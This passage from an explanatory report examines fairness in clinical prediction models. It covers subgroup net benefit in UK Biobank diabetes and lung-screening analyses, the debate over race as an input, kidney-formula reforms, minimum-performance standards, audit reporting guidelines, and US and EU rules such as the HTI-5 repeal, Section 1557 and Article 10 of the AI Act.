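Suppose treatment prevents half of the harm, so λ is 0.5. Without treatment, group A scores 0.80 and group B scores 0.90. With the model, they score 0.870 and 0.929, so the gap falls from 0.10 to about 0.06. The model brings group A, which has more illness to begin with, closer to group B, even though group B looked worse served when measured by ordinary net benefit.

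### Diabetes risk among UK Biobank participants

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this measure to 477,558 participants aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large research database. Their models predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that clinicians could refer people at high risk to a programme on diet and exercise. They used a threshold of 15% and set λ at 0.58, the reduction in risk reported for one such programme. The table gives the subgroup net benefit multiplied by 10,000.

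| Group | No one referred | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped the Asian group most. It narrowed that group's gap with the White group by 48 points (95% interval 32 to 66), only about a ninth of the original 421 points. Better referrals can do little about why diabetes is more common in one group.

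A model without ethnicity scored 32 points lower for the Asian group (16 to 49), so more than half of that group's gain depended on including ethnicity. That model underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups. White participants made up 94% of the data, so they largely determined the model's estimate of average risk.

Referring a random 5% of people would also have narrowed the gap between the White and Asian groups by 25 points, but only by harming both groups with needless referrals. An auditor who looked only at the gap would count this levelling down as an improvement.

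The results are projections, because nobody in the study was referred to a programme based on these models. They also assume that the programme works equally well for every group and that everyone referred takes part. If only half of the referred Asian participants could attend, and the rest were unaffected, the group's gain would fall from 55 points to about 28. The Asian and Black groups were small, at 2.1% and 1.6% of participants, which makes their results less precise.

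### When there are not enough places

If there is no limit on places, a hospital can use whichever model works best for each group without taking anything from the others. If places are limited, the hospital must choose between achieving the greatest total benefit and giving more help to the worst-off group.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured this trade-off for lung cancer screening, using 480,488 UK Biobank participants grouped by the deprivation of their area. They capped the number of scans at 3% of the population and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. Among the best available policies, the overall score varied by only 0.8 points per 10,000, while the score of the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. With a cap of 1%, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8. In this case, favouring the most deprived fifth would have lowered the overall score very little.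 Whether to accept even a small loss is a value judgement, though a health service could avoid the choice by paying for more scans.

### Whether race should be an input

The diabetes result supports including ethnicity in the model. In the UK, type 2 diabetes is about three to five times as common in minority ethnic communities, and a model that doesn't account for this difference may miss people who would benefit from referral. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite other comparisons in which models performed better for minority groups when attributes such as ethnicity were included.

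A glaucoma study gives less consistent support. In *The Impact of Race, Ethnicity, and Sex on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, Ravindranath, Stein and colleagues (2025) used the records of 39,090 patients at seven US eye centres to predict who would need surgery. According to Matos and colleagues, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.134 for models without sensitive attributes and 0.038 for models with them. On held-out patients from the centres that supplied the training data, the models without these attributes were less fair but had higher AUROCs. At two other centres, the models with them had higher AUROCs, but their fairness, measured by equalised odds, varied. Ravindranath and colleagues conclude that developers should test fairness on the patients a model will serve.

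A smaller demographic parity gap also doesn't show that the model flagged the right people. The label was surgery, which depends on doctors' decisions and patients' access to care as well as on the disease. A model that uses race or sex as inputs may learn to predict who usually gets surgery instead of who needs it.

The earlier example of selective testing shows how this can happen. Groups C and D each had 200 ill patients, but doctors had diagnosed 180 in group C and only 120 in group D. If the groups are the same size, a model given group membership will learn that people in group D are a third less likely to be ill. Including the attribute would then make the model more accurate against the records but less fair to group D. This may partly explain why including race lowered the true-positive rate for Black and Hispanic patients in the study of emergency admissions.

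Critics also object to race as a category. The NYC Health Department, which set up a coalition to remove race from clinical formulas, argues that racism, rather than race itself, influences health. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge the concern that using race as a predictor can make it seem like a fixed biological trait. Racial categories are also imprecise. "Asian", for example, covers both Indian and Chinese patients, whose diabetes rates differ.

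Some people defend race adjustments as a way to tailor care to the individual, or warn that tools will become less precise without them. The Digital Medicine Society replies that individual care should rely on the most relevant factors instead of broad racial categories. This works best when patients' records include those factors. Gao and colleagues describe a heart-failure study in which adding data on patients' social circumstances made the share flagged as high risk more equal across ethnic groups, without reducing overall accuracy. Without such data, removing race may only make the model's estimates worse.

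An auditor can test part of the dispute over using race in a clinical model by training the model with and without race and comparing each group's net benefit, using an independent measure of illness as the outcome. If including race leads to better decisions for the underserved group, anyone who removes it should justify the worse decisions that would result. But the test doesn't show whether patients would accept a race-based estimate, or whether a better measurement could replace race.

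### What happened when kidney medicine removed race

Clinical formulas provide some evidence of what happens after race is removed. A study reported in For The Record identified 48 clinical calculators that used race, only seven of which had been revised to exclude it. KFF reviewed the progress of the movement to remove race from clinical formulas in November 2026, including its implications for racial health disparities.

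The best-known case is the kidney function equation, whose adjustment for Black patients could delay a transplant. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the argument over removing the adjustment as a dispute about accuracy. Some experts thought removal would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it unscientific to divide patients into two racial categories without considering ancestry or social circumstances. A task force recommended a new equation in 2021, and the US transplant network required it for transplant candidates from July 2022.

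In 2023 the network also required transplant centres to credit waiting time to Black candidates whom the old equations had disadvantaged (HCPLive, 2026). The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* cites a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found the policy led to more transplants for Black patients. The article attributes the rise to the race-neutral calculation, but that calculation was already required when the policy took effect. The credited waiting time probably explains much of the increase, because it moved people up the list. If so, correcting the formula for new patients would not have been enough to repair the harm to those already waiting. Adoption of the race-neutral calculation is also uneven outside transplant centres, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026).

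A second formula rates the quality of donated kidneys, and it used to give kidneys from Black donors a worse rating. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares how many kidneys surgeons used before and after the formula changed.

| Kidneys from Black donors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated in the worst category | 36% | 20% |
| Share used, worst category | 37.0% | 34.4% |
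| Share used, best category | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| Share used, all categories | 66.9% | 71.5% |

The share of kidneys from Black donors that surgeons used fell in every quality category but rose by 4.6 percentage points overall, because the new formula moved many of these kidneys into better categories. An auditor who compared only kidneys with the same rating would have concluded that the change had backfired. The share used also rose by 2.0 points for other donors, so something other than the formula may have caused part of the increase. Because the number of donated kidneys fell, surgeons used 2,765 kidneys from Black donors, slightly down from 2,838.

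### A minimum for every group instead of equal rates

Even with the right inputs, a model may work better for one group than another. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as a true-positive rate of 80%, instead of equal rates.

It gives the example of a model that misses more cancers among Black patients than among White patients. The developers can flag more of the Black patients about whom the model is least certain, accepting more false alarms, until further changes would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, requiring equal detection rates gives the developers an incentive to miss more cancers among White patients. Setting a minimum detection rate for each group avoids this incentive, because lowering one group's rate doesn't help another group reach the minimum.

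The paper shows the difference on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, using selection rates. Enforcing parity raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Enforcing a minimum raised the rate for women to match that of men without lowering the rate for men, but overall accuracy was usually lower for the same degree of equality. These results come from the training data, so they show how the rule works but not how well it would work for new people.

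The argument against lowering anyone's rate is weaker when places are limited. Finding one patient's cancer doesn't require missing another's, but giving a sicker Black patient a place in a full care-management programme means someone else goes without. Unlike in levelling down, one patient gains what another loses.

The main objection to a minimum performance standard is that it tolerates lasting gaps. If a model must find at least 75% of ill patients in each group, one that finds 95% in one group and 76% in another would pass. A hospital could adopt one such model after another, with the same group at the bottom each time. The standard would give developers no reason to improve a model that already met it. Matos and colleagues favour minimum acceptable performance over parity regardless of the consequences, but they warn that a smaller benefit for one group can still be a problem, even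 if every group is better off than before.

A model can also meet any minimum true-positive rate by flagging everyone, which gives a rate of 100%. Requiring a higher net benefit in every group than either treating everyone or treating no one would rule out such a model. A single minimum net benefit for all groups would not work. For example, no model could meet a minimum of 0.12 in group B, where even a perfect model reaches only 0.100.

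Small groups make any minimum hard to verify. If a model flags 20 of a group's 25 ill patients (80%), the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 91%, which is too wide to confirm a minimum of 75%.

A hospital can combine these standards. It could refuse to use a model that fails the minimum for any group, and require the developer of a model that passes to report the remaining gap between groups and explain how they will improve the worse result.

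### Whether better scores lead to better health

There is little evidence that improving a fairness metric improves patients' health. Matos and colleagues conclude that existing metrics focus on statistical parity and don't measure effects on patient outcomes, which they consider arguably the most important concern. They also call the real-world effects of clinical prediction models disappointing, with a few exceptions such as FRAX, which predicts fractures, and QRISK3, which predicts heart disease and strokes. Making a model fairer can't help patients much if the model has little effect on their care.

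The kidney reforms come closer to providing the needed evidence, because researchers counted transplants. But the reforms changed a formula and credited waiting time. They did not adjust a model to satisfy a fairness metric. The counts also measure treatment, so they don't show how much longer or healthier the patients' lives were.

A direct test would randomly assign clinics to use one of two versions of a model, one with a smaller gap between groups, and then compare patients' health. Such a trial would be difficult because the expected difference in health is small. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in a group will have a serious complication without treatment, and a correction raises the model's true-positive rate for that group from 70% to 80%. The model then flags ten more of these patients. If clinicians treat 60% of those flagged, and treatment prevents a third of the complications,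 the correction prevents two more complications per 1,000 patients, lowering the complication rate from 8.6% to 8.4%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for true-positive rates, a trial would need about 300,000 patients from that group under each version to detect this difference.

The share of at-risk patients who get treatment would be much easier to study. In the same example, it rises from 42% to 48%, and a trial could detect this with about 1,070 at-risk patients under each version, which would mean enrolling about 10,700 patients from the group for each. The researchers would need to identify at-risk patients with a measure that treatment doesn't change. A difference in treatment rates would not prove that patients' health had improved, but where earlier trials have shown that the treatment works for similar patients, it would be much stronger evidence of better health than a smaller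 gap in the model's error rates.

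## Reporting an audit, and what the law requires

A hospital that buys a model often sees only the developer's summary of an audit, and a statement such as "no racial bias found" doesn't show whether the audit could have found any. Two sets of guidelines describe what auditors should publish. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. The STANDING Together recommendations, from the same year, cover health datasets, with 18 recommendations for people who document a dataset and 11 for people who use one.

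### What a reader needs to judge an audit

| What to report | Why it matters | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The groups, and whether patients, staff or software assigned them | Recording errors usually make a gap look smaller | STANDING Together |
| Patients in each group, and how many had the outcome | A true-positive rate depends only on the ill patients | TRIPOD+AI |
| The label, and whether doctors assessed it alike in every group | A distorted label can hide a gap | Both |
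| The threshold and the clinical reason for it | Error rates change with the threshold | TRIPOD+AI |
| Each group's own results, with uncertainty intervals | A gap or ratio alone can hide levelling down | TRIPOD+AI |
| The checks that the auditor did not do | Readers may assume the model passed them | Both, as part of limitations |

For the two-group example, the statement "the model satisfies equal opportunity" is true but not very informative. A useful report would give the threshold of 20% and explain that clinicians accept four needless interventions for each useful one. It would add that the model flagged 160 of 200 ill patients in group A (80%, 95% interval 74% to 85%) and 80 of 100 in group B (80%, 71% to 87%), and that 67% of the flags in group A and 47% in group B were correct. It would also state that there were too few patients to rule out a five-point gap and that nobody had compared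 the label with an independent measure of illness, so a hospital could see that the audit had not established equality.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard, so a study can follow every item even if its model is badly biased. Studies that follow it must report results for key subgroups, but it doesn't specify which subgroups or which fairness metric to use. Authors can therefore comply while choosing the comparisons that make their model look best, unless they publish their choices before seeing the results.

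### How often studies report fairness

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed highly cited papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric. They had expected the COVID-19 papers to use fairness metrics more often, because the metrics were well known by the time of the pandemic.

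| | Cardiovascular disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 23 | 22 |
| Evaluated a fairness metric | 0 | 0 |
| Built separate models for men and women | 6 | 2 |
| Built separate models by race or ethnicity | 0 | 0 |
| Had data on race or ethnicity | 14 | 10 |
| Of these, more than half of participants from one group | 13 | 5 |

The zeros partly reflect a narrow definition. Rountree and colleagues did not count comparing performance across groups, for example AUROC by sex, as using a fairness metric, but Matos and colleagues do. The papers Rountree and colleagues reviewed made such comparisons fairly often but rarely discussed what a difference meant for fairness.

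The last row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample that exactly matched the US population would be more than half White. The number of patients in each smaller group matters more. One of the cardiovascular studies used over 9 million records, less than 15% of them from patients recorded in an ethnic group other than White. That could still be more than a million people, enough to report separate results for several groups.

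Seven of the 12 COVID-19 papers on the general population had no data on race or ethnicity. Three of those cited a lack of diverse data, one assumed that everyone was White, and three did not mention the subject.

The review covered only two diseases and the first 1,000 search results for each. The search took place in November 2023, before either set of guidelines came out, so the review can't show whether they have improved reporting.

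### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

Journals can require a checklist, but many commercial models never appear in a journal. In the United States, a federal rule called HTI-1, finalised in December 2023, required some disclosure from companies that sell electronic record systems. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. From January 2025, companies whose certified software supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool.

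According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, these "source attributes" included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks, performance and fairness testing. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks, including the risk of unfairness.

HTI-1 did not set a fairness metric or a minimum result. If a developer had no fairness results from outside data, the software could mark them as unavailable. Developers also reported this information themselves, so a hospital still had to test the tool on its own patients. But a hospital that saw a blank entry for external fairness testing would at least have known that the check was missing.

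The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed both duties in October 2026 with a rule called HTI-5. It had first proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agency eventually cut only 14, but kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, so developers remain under the old duty until then.

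The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the cuts as a way to reduce burdens on developers and promote innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC dropped the disclosures on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The expected $1.55 billion saving covers every change in HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost.

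ONC had gone further in the proposal, writing that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a source attribute. It also said that the disclosures had not brought the expected benefits, and that developers thought it unfair that uncertified competitors were exempt. The California Department of Justice (2026) answered these points in a comment letter. It had been asking hospitals about bias in their commercial tools since 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and hospitals reported that they generally knew little about how vendors built their models. Some hospitals had removed race from a tool's data without reporting any check on whether that reduced bias.

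Much of the disagreement is about who the disclosures were for. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay by a company founder, argues that they were meant mainly for hospital procurement officers and quality committees, who needed a standard format to compare vendors. Without them, it says, each hospital now has to get the same information itself. The essay also disputes that the FDA can fill the gap. Many clinical tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and a 2025 analysis found that most public summaries of the AI devices the agency had cleared lacked details such as sample sizes and patients' demographics.

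Neither side has strong evidence about the effect of the disclosures. They had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC proposed to end them, which left little time to study their use. California's letter cites a survey in which about 90% of some 150 respondents called transparency about AI important, but the respondents belonged to a coalition that promotes responsible health AI. The survey measured support for disclosure, not whether hospitals used the information or rejected a biased tool because of it.

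From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. That will be easier for a large hospital system than for a small hospital with little bargaining power.

### What remains of the Section 1557 duty

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC pointed to implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Section 1557 bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from printed risk charts to AI models that support clinical decisions.

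Under the regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of them. Those two duties took effect in May 2025.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists the affected provisions, which are void to the extent that they define sex discrimination to include gender identity, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so all three duties on decision tools still apply. However, federal officials will not use the void provisions to pursue discrimination based on gender identity.

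The duties also have gaps. A hospital searching for tools that use race would miss an X-ray model that takes only an image as input, even though such models can detect race from the image. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. The regulation doesn't prescribe a metric or require an audit. When the US health department issued it, officials said that "reasonable efforts" would depend partly on a hospital's resources and on whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination. The California Department of Justice warned that ending the disclosures would make compliance much harder, because hospitals would keep their legal duty but lose a source of that information.

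### The 2025 order on disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A disparate-impact case does not require proof of intent. Most of the gaps that fairness metrics detect would raise a question of disparate impact. For example, the algorithm that predicted cost did not use race.

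In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to consider repealing them. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the 1964 ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. An executive order can't amend a statute, and this one left the text of Section 1557 and its regulation on decision tools unchanged.

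The order mainly affects who is likely to bring a case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement largely to federal agencies. Courts have disagreed about whether patients can bring such claims under Section 1557. A hospital whose race-blind model misses more ill Black patients is therefore less likely to face a federal investigation than before the order. A formula that explicitly adjusts for race, however, can be challenged as disparate treatment.

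State law can still apply. The California Department of Justice gives examples of AI use that could violate California law, and one closely resembles the cost algorithm. In that example, a system uses predictions from past insurance claims to decide who gets care, and so denies services to groups that have historically had poor access to it.

### Why the four-fifths ratio doesn't settle a legal case

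Audit software often reports whether the ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8, and users may mistake this for a legal test. The threshold comes from hiring guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but they may also find adverse impact when the ratio is higher, or find none when it is lower.

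A ratio of 0.8 or higher can still support a finding of adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. Suppose an employer hires 50% of 10,000 male applicants and 42% of 10,000 female applicants. The ratio is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Rejecting one person because of her race can be enough for disparate treatment, whatever the ratio.

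A low ratio also does not prove unlawful discrimination by itself. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. Even when there are many applicants, an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

The ratio is even less suitable for medicine, where the guidelines don't apply and groups often differ in how ill they are. In the two-group example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.71, but the model leaves 76% of group A and 83% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.92. The model therefore fails or passes depending on whether the auditor treats being flagged or not being flagged as the favourable result.

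The cost algorithm is a more serious example. The hospital automatically put forward about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. The ratio is 0.63, so a four-fifths check would have suggested discrimination against White patients, although the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data behind a model more directly than US law does. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. Most software for diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into this category.

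Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting where it will be used. The provider must also state what it assumes the data measure. For a model trained on costs, that should mean stating that cost stands in for need, an assumption an assessor could then question.

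Checking for racial bias requires data on race, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive, as it does data on health and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the AI Act allows providers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Providers must record why they needed the data, restrict access to them, not pass them to others, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. This permission is of little use where hospitals never recorded ethnicity. Age and sex are not classed as sensitive, so comparing groups by them is easier.

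Like the US rules, Article 10 doesn't name a fairness metric or an acceptable gap. Article 13 comes closer to the disclosures the United States is ending. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves providers considerable room to decide what to include.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems listed by their use, such as those that triage emergency patients, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act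 under which Article 10 would not apply to them directly.
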